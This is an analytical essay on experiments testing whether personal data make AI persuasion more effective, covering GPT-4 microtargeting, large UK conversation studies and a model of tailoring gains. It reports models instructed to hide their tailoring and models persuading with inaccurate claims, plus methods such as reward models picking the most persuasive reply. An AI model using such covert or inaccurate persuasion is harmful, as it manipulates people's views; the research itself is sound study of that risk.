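# What null results on personalized AI persuasion show about the limits of modeling a person

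## Two readings of a null result

Personalized persuasion means using data about a person to decide what to say to change what that person thinks or does. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle's advice to orators. Political campaigns turned it into an industry called microtargeting, which uses data about individuals or narrow groups to choose whom to address or what to tell them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, date much of the press attention to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election.

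Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removed most of the cost of tailoring messages. A campaign that once paid for five versions of a leaflet can now have a model write a new message for every voter, or hold a separate conversation with each. The models persuade well, but in most of the large experiments so far, giving them data about the person has added little. Many people had expected that data to be the main source of danger.

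There is now little doubt that AI systems are persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 15 minutes. AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points with paid preparation and cash prizes, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

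Personal data seems to add little to effects of that size. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated from conversations with UK adults that information about the user added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Hackenburg and Margetts detected no advantage when GPT-4 wrote its messages from demographic profiles. Other results are more favorable to tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals, and in one of them personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones. The literature summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists successes with messages matched to personality or values, along with large studies that found little benefit.

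### Weak model or low ceiling

Personalization may have produced only small gains in these experiments because the persuaders had poor user models. A user model is whatever a persuader knows or infers about a person and uses to predict that person's responses. On this weak-model reading, the contact was too short or the measures too blunt, and better modeling would raise the gain. On the ceiling reading, people differ less than one would think in which messages move them. If the argument that works best on one person works best on nearly everybody, even a perfect user model would add little. The weak-model reading predicts that a system with years of somebody's messages, purchases and chat history could gain much more from personalization, while the ceiling reading predicts that the gain would stay small.

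In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The post does not mention personal data. Altman came closer to the weak-model reading two years later, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He repeated a warning he had once heard that people who feel immune to propaganda are wrong, because its makers have not "found the right thing for you yet". On that view, some message would persuade each person, but propagandists have not always found it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade".

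Hackenburg and Margetts call their null result "a lower bound" on what language models can do with microtargeting, because they tried one model and one way of prompting it. They offer three possible causes. GPT-4 may misjudge what the members of a demographic group believe. It may treat everyone in a varied group as its most typical member, and so write stereotyped messages. Or the best case for a policy may rest on features that appeal to almost any reader. The first two causes fit the weak-model reading and the third is the ceiling reading, so Hackenburg and Margetts leave both open.

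Jake Teeny of Northwestern and Sandra Matz of Columbia, who study personalized persuasion, lean toward the weak-model explanation. *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), an account of their work, says that demographic data may be too broad to be much use, while beliefs, values and personality traits should allow finer tailoring. Teeny gives the example of a science-fiction fan who gets an advertisement for a fantasy film but dislikes dragons and elves.

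The UK study leans toward the other reading. It points out that personalization can succeed only if people differ in which messages persuade them, and it takes its small estimate as support for theories that assume little such variation. One work it cites, the political scientist Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), argues that new information moves people of very different backgrounds in the same direction. The study also raises the possibility of "hard psychological limits" to persuadability, citing the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think persuasion has a high "irreducible error", meaning an element of chance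 that no skill can remove, and that trained humans already perform close to the limit.

Several of these arguments do not concern personalization. A general limit on persuadability restricts how far any message can move people, but they may still differ in what moves them. An AI system could also be a superhuman persuader using only generic messages, chosen without data about the recipient, and the contest with the debaters goes some way toward showing this. The contest does not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who made a prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Participants gave up nothing by rating a policy, and at most a £1 bonus when the same researchers measured donations.

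### Effects, controls and outcomes

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference in a measured outcome between people who received the message and a control group that did not. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in whether they received the message. They need the control group because answers also shift for other reasons, such as the news or answering the same question twice.

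Effects are measured in percentage points. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, one point is a hundredth of the scale. When the outcome is an act such as signing a petition, one point means one more signer in every hundred people. If the average effect is 8.5 points, half the participants might have moved by 17 points and the rest not at all. An experimenter can't directly measure the effect on one person, because nobody both has and hasn't had the conversation. Researchers therefore have to compare groups to estimate how much the effect varies between people, which is one reason this variation is so hard to measure.

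The gain from personalization is the persuasive effect of the personalized attempt minus that of the best generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* also tested appeals that fitted somebody else, and these did worse than generic appeals in both studies. So an experimenter who compared well-matched messages only with badly matched ones would count the harm of a bad match as a benefit of a good one.

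A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that chance adds to an estimate. The UK gain of 0.43 points has a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and a procedure that produces such intervals captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The interval excludes zero, so this is strictly a small positive result, not a null. It also excludes a gain as large as one point. A result is strictly null when its interval includes zero, and the width of the interval then matters more than the null label. An interval from −3 to +3, for example, is compatible with both no gain and a gain of two points.

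The choice of outcome may matter as much as any of this. Most studies of AI persuasion use surveys to measure attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also measured behavior by asking participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of their two experiments, conversations with AI raised signing by 19.7 points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The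 researchers warn that comparisons based on attitudes, including those between personalized and generic messages, may mislead about behavior. Eight strategies are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the researchers did not test personalization itself, so their warning is more a reason for doubt than evidence that personalization has an effect on behavior that surveys miss.

People's ratings of how persuasive a message was are a still weaker measure. *Sensed but Not Told* treats these ratings as a separate outcome from attitude change, with good reason. In the charitable-giving studies it reviews, changing a chatbot's style altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations.

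### Four parts of an effect

Let T_ij be the effect of message j on person i: how much higher that person's outcome would be with the message than without it. Any set of such effects splits into four parts:

T_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij

Here m is the average effect over all people and all messages. The term a_i is person i's general persuadability, which is how much more or less messages move them than they move the average person. The term b_j is message j's general quality, which is how much better or worse it works than the average message across all people. The term g_ij is how far the effect of message j on person i is above or below the sum of the other three terms. The terms a, b and g each average to zero. Splitting the effect this way requires no assumptions about psychology.

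An invented example shows why it is useful. There are two pairs of people and two messages for the same policy, one about jobs and one about health. The entries are the messages' effects in points.

| Person | Jobs message | Health message |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |
| Cara | 10 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 10 |

Ann moves four points more than Ben on either message, so a campaign that can afford to reach only one of them should pick her. But the jobs message is four points better for both, so a campaign that sends it to both, for an average of 8, gains nothing from tailoring. Every g is zero for this pair. Cara and Dev are equally persuadable on average, and the two messages are equally good on average, so all of the variation is in g. Sending either message to both yields an average of 6, while sending each of them the right message yields 10, a gain of 4 points from personalization.

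Selection is using data to decide whom to address, such as Ann rather than Ben, and it draws on a_i. Finding a good generic message draws on b_j. Only tailoring draws on g_ij, the person-by-message variation. People often don't distinguish these when they talk about "knowing your audience", and some of the evidence doesn't separate them either. In the petition experiments, attitudes moved mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign could use these large differences between people to choose its targets, but they are not a reason to tell the two groups different things.

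### What a better user model could add

Suppose a persuader has K messages that are equally good on average, so every b_j is zero and any of them can serve as the generic message. Suppose also that the values of g are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If s is 3 points, about two thirds of person-message pairs fall within 3 points of the result expected from the person's general persuadability.

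For each person, the user model gives every message a score that predicts g. The correlation between predicted and true g is r, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect knowledge. If the scores are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a message with score z has an average true g of r × s × z. With s = 3 and r = 0.5, a message that scores 2 adds about 3 extra points, compared with 6 if the model were perfect, because part of the high score is luck.

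The persuader sends each person the message with the highest score. The highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value E(K), which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The chosen message therefore has an average g of r × s × E(K). A generic message, sent to everyone, has an average g of zero. The difference is

gain ≈ r × s × E(K)

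If some messages are better than others on average, the gain is smaller, because the best generic message already has the highest b_j and the persuader accepts a lower one whenever they send a different message.

For ten messages the formula yields these gains, in points:

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| s = 1 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| s = 3 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 4.62 |

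The figure 0.46, close to the UK estimate, appears three times. With s = 3 and r = 0.1, people differ widely in what moves them, but the user model barely tracks those differences. A perfect model would gain 4.6 points, increasing an effect of 8.5 by more than half. With s = 0.3 and r = 1, the user model is already perfect, so the gain cannot rise above 0.46. These are the weak-model and ceiling readings in their pure forms. The truth may well lie between them, as in the middle case of s = 1 and r = 0.3, where a perfect model would gain about 1.5 points.

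A small gain therefore does not show whether r or s is small, even in a large sample. Adding participants narrows the interval around the product of r and s, but a small value of either factor can make the product small. Distinguishing them requires a study that measures one factor separately, for instance by testing many messages on comparable groups of people to estimate s.

The quantity r measures only how well the persuader knows which of the available messages will do unusually well with a particular person. A system might predict someone's votes, purchases and opinions almost perfectly and still have an r near zero.

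### What the formula holds fixed

The formula assumes normal variation, a single exposure and a fixed set of messages, and each assumption could fail in a way that matters.

Normal variation has thin tails. Suppose instead that one pairing of person and message in ten thousand had a g of 50 points. A perfect user model with ten messages would find such a message for about one person in a thousand. That would add 0.05 points to the average gain, far too little for any experiment so far to detect. Altman's warning about "the right thing for you" may be about rare, large effects like these, and average effects provide almost no evidence for or against it.

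With repeated exposure, a persuader can learn from each response, which raises r. Small gains might then accumulate, or they might fade before they add up. In the study that tested AI against debaters, an immediate effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later. A half-point gain that decayed at the same rate would be very hard to detect by then.

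The fixed message set is the assumption a more capable persuader is most likely to break. The value of s depends on both the population and the set of messages. Ten paraphrases of one argument will have a tiny s even among people who would respond very differently to arguments that nobody has written. Adding more messages of the same kind helps only slowly, since going from ten to a hundred raises E(K) by about 63%. Adding messages that differ in kind raises s, and the gain rises in proportion to s.

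The UK experiments come close to demonstrating that choosing among options helps only as much as the options differ. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies by their predicted effect on the person's view. At each turn the system generated at least 12 candidates and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models but only about 0.63 for the most advanced ones, and the researchers suspect that the advanced models' candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much. Some of what the reward model picked up was surely general quality rather than fit to the person, so these gains don't estimate s, but the same arithmetic applies.

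A small s, measured on the messages that today's models write, would not establish the ceiling reading for good, because that reading also covers messages that do not exist yet. But more varied messages can be less persuasive on average. Two of the psychological strategies in the UK study, moral reframing and deep canvassing (a style of conversation built on listening and shared experience), did worse on average than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. An unusual message has to suit its recipient well enough to make up for a low b_j.

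A stronger persuader might also exploit much of the person-by-message variation without a user model. In the contest with the debaters, AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 and lost its advantage. One explanation they consider is that people who encounter more claims are more likely to encounter the arguments they are most receptive to. Their data cannot distinguish this from two simpler explanations, that each claim adds a little or that the number of claims itself makes a case look strong. If the first explanation is right, a generic conversation that covers every good argument already includes the one a perfect user model would have picked, so personalization could show almost no gain even in a population where s is large.

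## GPT-4 messages written from demographic profiles

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4, then the strongest model open to the public, write political messages for Americans based on what those people had just reported about themselves. Later models have surpassed it, and one short message is a more modest attempt at persuasion than the conversations researchers now test. But the experiment included two comparisons that many studies of tailoring lack, and it led to a published dispute over whether poor data explained the result.

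The 8,587 participants came from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies. Each began by reporting ten attributes. Seven were demographic (age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation and location) and three were political (party, ideology and engagement with politics). Hackenburg and Margetts chose them partly because campaigns can find such facts in voter databases. A web application then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

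- The control group (10% of participants) read no message.
- The generic group (16%) read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any data about them.
- The correctly tailored group (64%) read a message that GPT-4 wrote from one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes.
- The wrongly tailored group (10%) read a message that GPT-4 wrote from attributes they did not have.

The application also picked one of four issues at random: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Each message argued for a position on that issue in about 200 words. Everyone then answered five questions about their support for the position.

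For the generic messages, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and write an argument that would persuade "a person". For the tailored messages, they told it to act as a specialist in microtargeting. They listed the attributes of "person X" in the prompt and told GPT-4 to use them to choose its arguments, tone and style, but to hide the tailoring by not mentioning them in the message. They expected covert tailoring to have the largest effect because earlier research had found that people think less of a message once they realize that someone has targeted them.

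### Less persuasive than the generic message

The table gives the persuasive effect of each kind of message in points of support. The last two columns compare the correctly tailored messages with each of the others.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored | Correct minus generic | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 | −0.01 |
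| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 | +3.08 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 | +4.66 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 | +0.27 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 | +1.71 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its P value is below 0.05. Compared with the wrongly tailored messages, the generic ones did significantly better (P = 0.016), but the correctly tailored ones did not (P = 0.152).

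Results varied by issue. The tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones on China sanctions and NATO. They were more persuasive on digital privacy, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Support for renewable energy was so high at the start that no kind of message had a detectable effect, so that issue provides little evidence about tailoring.

Giving GPT-4 more data made little difference. Each extra attribute was associated with a rise of 0.13 points in the persuasive effect (P = 0.20), and no attribute was a better basis for tailoring than the others. People aged 46 or over responded better to tailored messages than younger people. But Hackenburg and Margetts checked six characteristics for such differences, and six independent checks have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive.

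### What the null result excludes

A difference and its P value are enough to calculate a rough confidence interval. A P value of 0.226 means that the difference is 1.21 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The standard error is therefore 1.37 / 1.21, or about 1.13 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3.6 to +0.9 points.

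That rules out an average gain from personalization of a full point, about a sixth of the generic effect, but not the 0.43-point gain found in the UK conversations, so the two results are compatible.

The same arithmetic gives an interval of about −0.07 to +0.33 points for each added attribute. Going from one attribute to nine adds eight, for a total between −0.6 and +2.6 points. A direct comparison of messages based on one attribute with messages based on nine found no significant difference (P = 0.805), but the experiment can't rule out that using all nine adds a point or two to the effect.

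The first of these intervals is wide mainly because the effect of tailoring varied from issue to issue. Judging by their P values, the four separate differences between tailored and generic messages have standard errors of about 1.1 to 1.4 points. If the effect had been the same on every issue, combining the four would have lowered the standard error to about 0.6, and the average shortfall would have been statistically significant. The larger standard error of 1.13 presumably allows for the variation between issues. GPT-4's tailoring probably did some harm on these four issues, but whether it would do harm on others is much less certain. The experiment needed more issues to settle that, because recruiting more participants for the same four would not have helped much.

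A persuader who has data about a person can always ignore them and send the generic message. Used well, a user model therefore cannot make a persuader worse off on average, and the gain in the formula r × s × E(K) never falls below zero. Yet on China sanctions, tailoring reduced GPT-4's persuasive effect by more than four points. GPT-4 had instructions to build its case around the attributes and no feedback on whether doing so worked. Hackenburg and Margetts measured the effect of telling GPT-4 to tailor, which may be well below the value of the data to a persuader who used them better.

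The tailored instructions, unlike the generic ones, also mentioned microtargeting and told GPT-4 to conceal that it knew anything about the reader. Either difference could have made the writing worse. Hackenburg and Margetts left the generic messages out of their main analysis of the number of attributes because the prompts differed slightly. The interval from −3.6 to +0.9 therefore applies only to one prompt and one kind of profile, not to tailoring in general.

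### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that correctly tailored messages raised support by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by only 0.96, a highly significant difference (P < 0.001). Generic messages raised support by 2.75 points more than correctly tailored ones. Without the generic group, they could have reported a large benefit from personalization, and a campaign that acted on that result would have lost support by replacing its generic message with tailored ones.

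Part of the difference between matched and mismatched messages may come from the harm a bad match does, and even well-matched messages may be worse than a good generic one in other respects. In the notation of the four-part split, suppose a generic message has a b of 3 points and suits everyone equally, so its g is zero. The tailored messages have a b of zero, with a g of +2 for the right reader and −2 for the wrong one. Matched messages then do 4 points better than mismatched ones but 1 point worse than the generic message.

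If the NATO result arose in this way, it is evidence against the most extreme form of the ceiling reading. It would mean that people differ in which arguments for NATO move them and that GPT-4 picked up some of those differences, but that its messages lost more in general quality than they gained in fit.

The difference could also come from the mix of messages each group read. The sample leaned liberal and Democratic, so the false profiles probably described conservatives and Republicans more often than the true ones did. If GPT-4 wrote weaker arguments for NATO when addressing conservatives, the wrongly tailored group would have moved less even if everyone responded to arguments in the same way. A cleaner test would give each person in the mismatched group a message that GPT-4 had written for another participant, so that both groups read the same set of messages.

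The pattern was reversed for digital privacy. The tailored messages had a small lead over the generic ones, but messages written from false attributes had the same lead, so if it was more than chance, it did not come from accurate information about the reader.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* shows how much the apparent benefit of personalization depends on the comparison. In the second of its two studies, participants rated the persuasiveness of AI-written donation appeals on a seven-point scale. Appeals that fitted the reader averaged 4.93, generic appeals 4.94, and appeals that fitted somebody else 4.55. The personalized appeals therefore scored 0.38 points higher than the mismatched ones but no higher than the generic ones.

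Some of the best-known evidence for tailoring to personality cannot show whether good matches helped or bad matches hurt. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) related people's ratings of political advertisements to the difference between the reader's score for openness to experience and the advertisement's. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, and only the last of their four studies included generic advertisements.

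### Stereotypes, misjudgment or broad appeal

Hackenburg and Margetts's own data allow a partial check on each of the three explanations they offered for the null result.

The paper supports the idea that GPT-4 misjudges what groups believe by citing an evaluation of nine language models on the opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States. None of the models reproduced the groups' political opinions accurately, and telling a model to answer as a member of the group barely helped. But if GPT-4's assumptions about its readers had been entirely wrong, messages written from their true attributes should have been no more persuasive than messages written from false ones. This was the result on digital privacy. On NATO, the messages written from true attributes were more persuasive, and if that difference reflects fit at all, GPT-4 must have got something right about its readers.

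The worry about stereotypes comes from how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well. Research that Hackenburg and Margetts cite suggests that this can push a model toward a group's most common opinion, at the expense of its members' other opinions. A message for a Democrat would then address the typical Democrat and might put off those who are nothing like the typical one. The problem should ease as the profile grows, since far fewer people share nine attributes than share one. The estimate of 0.13 points per attribute is too uncertain to confirm or rule this out.

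A longer profile may also help only if the model can combine its parts. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote one sentence for each trait, and they went back to using one trait per advertisement. If GPT-4 also treated age, religion and party separately, eight more attributes would have given it eight more things to mention without adding much to its understanding of the reader.

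Broad appeal could explain why the generic messages succeeded, but not why the tailored ones did worse, since GPT-4 could have used the same arguments in both. GPT-4 probably had strong general arguments on NATO and China, and the instruction to tailor its messages led it to use weaker ones.

In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study* (2024), Hackenburg narrowed the explanations to two, similar to the ceiling and weak-model readings. Margetts added that the research went "some way towards challenging" technology leaders' grand claims about microtargeting. That is fair for claims about GPT-4 as it was in 2023, but the research does not test predictions about later systems with more data.

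### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

Teeny and Matz responded with a letter in the journal that had published the experiment, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, titled "We need to understand 'When' not 'If' generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion". According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they warned against treating the result as conclusive. They said tailoring might have failed because GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough and because it had worked from "simple sociodemographics" when it needed "rich psychological characteristics". They argued that a null result was to be expected with that kind of data.

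On the first point, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the evidence of personalization was marginal, though statistically significant. After reading their message, participants had rated what sort of person it would persuade, on a scale from someone very different from themselves to someone very similar. Those with a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those with a generic one to answer "somewhat similar".

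They may have conceded too much. GPT-4 was told to hide the tailoring, so readers noticing nothing special about a message was partly a sign that GPT-4 had followed its instructions. The tailored messages also did 4.65 points worse than the generic ones on China sanctions, which should not have happened if they were generic in all but name. They differed in some way, even if the difference came from the rest of the prompt. The results look more like bad personalization than no personalization. Either way, they are a poor guide to what a good user model could do, which was Teeny and Matz's main point.

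The second objection is harder to settle. Hackenburg and Margetts called the null result "puzzling" because decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender play a large part in people's attitudes, votes and responses to messages. They also pointed out that campaigns have these facts about voters but rarely have personality scores. Earlier evidence had also given some reason to expect an effect. A large study by Ben Tappin and colleagues had found that targeting by demographic and political attributes could beat other strategies, depending on the issue.

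But r depends on predicting which argument for a policy, such as sanctions on China, would change a person's mind. Much of this defense is instead about predicting what people already think, and knowing that someone is a Republican does help a great deal with that. Works that the reply cites, such as *The American Voter*, are largely about where opinions and votes come from.

The case for psychological traits has the same gap. A personality test may well reveal more about someone than their age and education do, but whether it reveals more about which arguments will persuade them has to be tested. Hackenburg and Margetts noted that several of the studies in the letter, unlike their own, had not directly measured attitude change in a randomized experiment. Neither side had an experiment that tested the question directly by giving the same model both kinds of data about the same people and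 comparing each set of messages with generic ones.

The argument about what data campaigns hold was a good reason to test demographics first, since a study of realistic microtargeting should use realistic data. But it is irrelevant to the ceiling reading, and it may also be getting weaker. In Kellogg Insight, Teeny describes chat histories as a window into people's private thoughts and feelings, and suggests that a chatbot could prompt its users to reveal information useful for targeting them. A company that runs a popular chatbot would not be limited to a voter file.

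The reply also pointed out that the original paper had called its result a lower bound, and Hackenburg and Margetts were right that they had never declared personalization ineffective. But a lower bound of zero is not very informative, since ignoring the data already guarantees a gain of zero. It is more useful to check whether other teams using other methods also find no gain, and at least one did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared customized arguments with generic ones, and Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument. This second null result makes it less likely that the first was a quirk of one prompt, although both attempts could have failed for the same reason.

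Teeny and Matz have since turned their "when, not if" into a scheme for classifying studies. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, their 2026 review, sorts experiments by the personal data they use, the complexity of the personalization and how the message reaches its audience. These distinctions are sensible, and Hackenburg and Margetts tested only a small part of the range they cover. But Kellogg Insight's account of the scheme doesn't list the choice of comparison message as a category, and on NATO that choice alone determined whether tailoring appeared to gain nearly five points or lose nearly three.

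## Political conversations with 19 language models in the UK

The people who read GPT-4's messages in 2023 could not reply to them. In a conversation, an AI system can also tailor its argument to a person by responding to what they say. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether personal data make AI systems more persuasive in such conversations. These were the largest experiments on AI persuasion at the time, and *Science* published the results in December 2025.

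The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults recruited through Prolific. Many people took part more than once, and in an earlier preprint Hackenburg and colleagues counted each response as a separate participant. The AI argued for one of 707 political positions, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public or lifting the two-child cap on benefits. The 19 models ranged from very small open-source ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, two of the most advanced at the time.

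Participants first answered three questions about the position, each on a 0–100 scale, and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with the AI for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as cats or dogs.

For each persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or presenting facts. Separately, they randomized whether the AI received personal data. Everyone wrote down their reasons beforehand, so any effect of writing them down was the same in both groups.

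### Three ways of using personal data

The simplest method was to put the data in the prompt. In the first of the three studies, the prompt gave the AI the person's starting view and written reasons for it, and instructed it to use them to tailor its replies. In the other two, the prompt also included nine more attributes: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the starting view and how important the issue was to the person.

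The second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers predicted each person's final answers from their starting view, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond that prediction, and trained open-source models on 9,270 of them. The AI had received personal data in about half of these conversations, so the examples included successful uses of such data.

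The third method used a reward model, which the researchers made by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first study. They cut each conversation off at successive turns and trained the model to predict, from the exchange so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. About half the training examples included a profile of the person. In live conversations, the reward model picked the best of 12 candidate replies at every turn, or the best of 20 in the third study. For a random half of participants, its input also included their profiles.

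One complaint about the experiment with GPT-4's messages is that the model had no feedback on whether its tailoring worked. This method addresses that complaint because the reward model learned from thousands of conversations with known results.

### Less than half a point

The effect was 8.5 points without personal data, and personalization added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) across all methods and studies. The average effect over all the persuasive conditions was about 9.4 points. The next table gives the eleven estimates behind the 0.43-point average. "Developer-trained" models, such as GPT-4o, had already been trained extensively for conversation by their makers. The researchers did that training themselves for the open-source models.

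| Study | Models | Method | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first chat | Open-source | Prompt | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first chat | Developer-trained | Prompt | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second chat | Developer-trained | Prompt | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open-source | Prompt | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open-source | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Open-source | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
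| 2 | Open-source | Fine-tuning and reward model | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developer-trained | Prompt | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developer-trained | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer-trained | Prompt | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer-trained | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

No estimate is above one point, but several intervals extend to nearly two. The experiments rule out an average gain of a full point across the methods, but they don't rule out a gain that large for some individual methods.

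The two highest estimates come from open-source models with a reward model. They average about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.15 for the two open-source conditions in the same study that had no reward model. This difference fits the weak-model reading, since only the reward model had been trained to predict persuasion. But chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen, and the developer-trained models don't show the same pattern. The eleven estimates vary no more than they would if the true gain were 0.43 points in every case.

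### Information and other sources of persuasion

Most of the other changes that the researchers tested made a bigger difference than personal data:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
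| Reward model, developer-trained models | 0.63 |
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them presumably came from how OpenAI trained the newer one after pretraining. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while the information prompt was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know.

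The 0.43 points are the average difference between using each of the eight strategies with and without personal data, not a gain over the best generic attempt. Averaged across the strategies, personalized conversations raised agreement by about 9 points, while conversations with the information prompt raised it by 10.6. A campaign that used the information prompt without personal data would therefore have raised agreement more than one that had the data but picked its strategy at random.

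The researchers attribute much of the variation in persuasiveness to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims that the AI makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If that rate held generally, the whole benefit of personal data would equal that of one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive model in the experiments, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

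The link between claims and persuasion is less certain than the figure of 0.30 suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and a prompt that calls for evidence may also change a conversation's tone and structure. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. When Chen and colleagues later tried the same information prompt on newer models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. GPT-4.1 raised support for its position by 17.1 points with a plain prompt and 12.7 with the information prompt. The best generic strategy evidently depends on the model, and the value of personal data may too.

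To estimate the combined effect of these changes, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data. These conversations moved people by an average of 15.9 points. The small gain from personal data therefore does not reflect a general limit on how far a nine-minute conversation can move people.

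A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. The estimates of the gain from personal data use only the answers people gave right after the conversation. The effect of arguments chosen for a person might fade more slowly, but if the gain faded at the same rate as the overall effect, less than 0.2 points of it would have remained after a month.

### A comparison group that could also adapt

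Suppose a woman opposes a net-zero target because she is worried about her heating bill. An AI given her written reasons can address the bill in its first message, while an AI without them can ask what she thinks and address the bill after her first reply. The second AI is using in-conversation adaptation, which means adjusting to what a person says during the exchange without data supplied beforehand. Seven of the eight strategy prompts told the AI to stay flexible enough to respond to the user's statements and questions, whether or not it had a profile.

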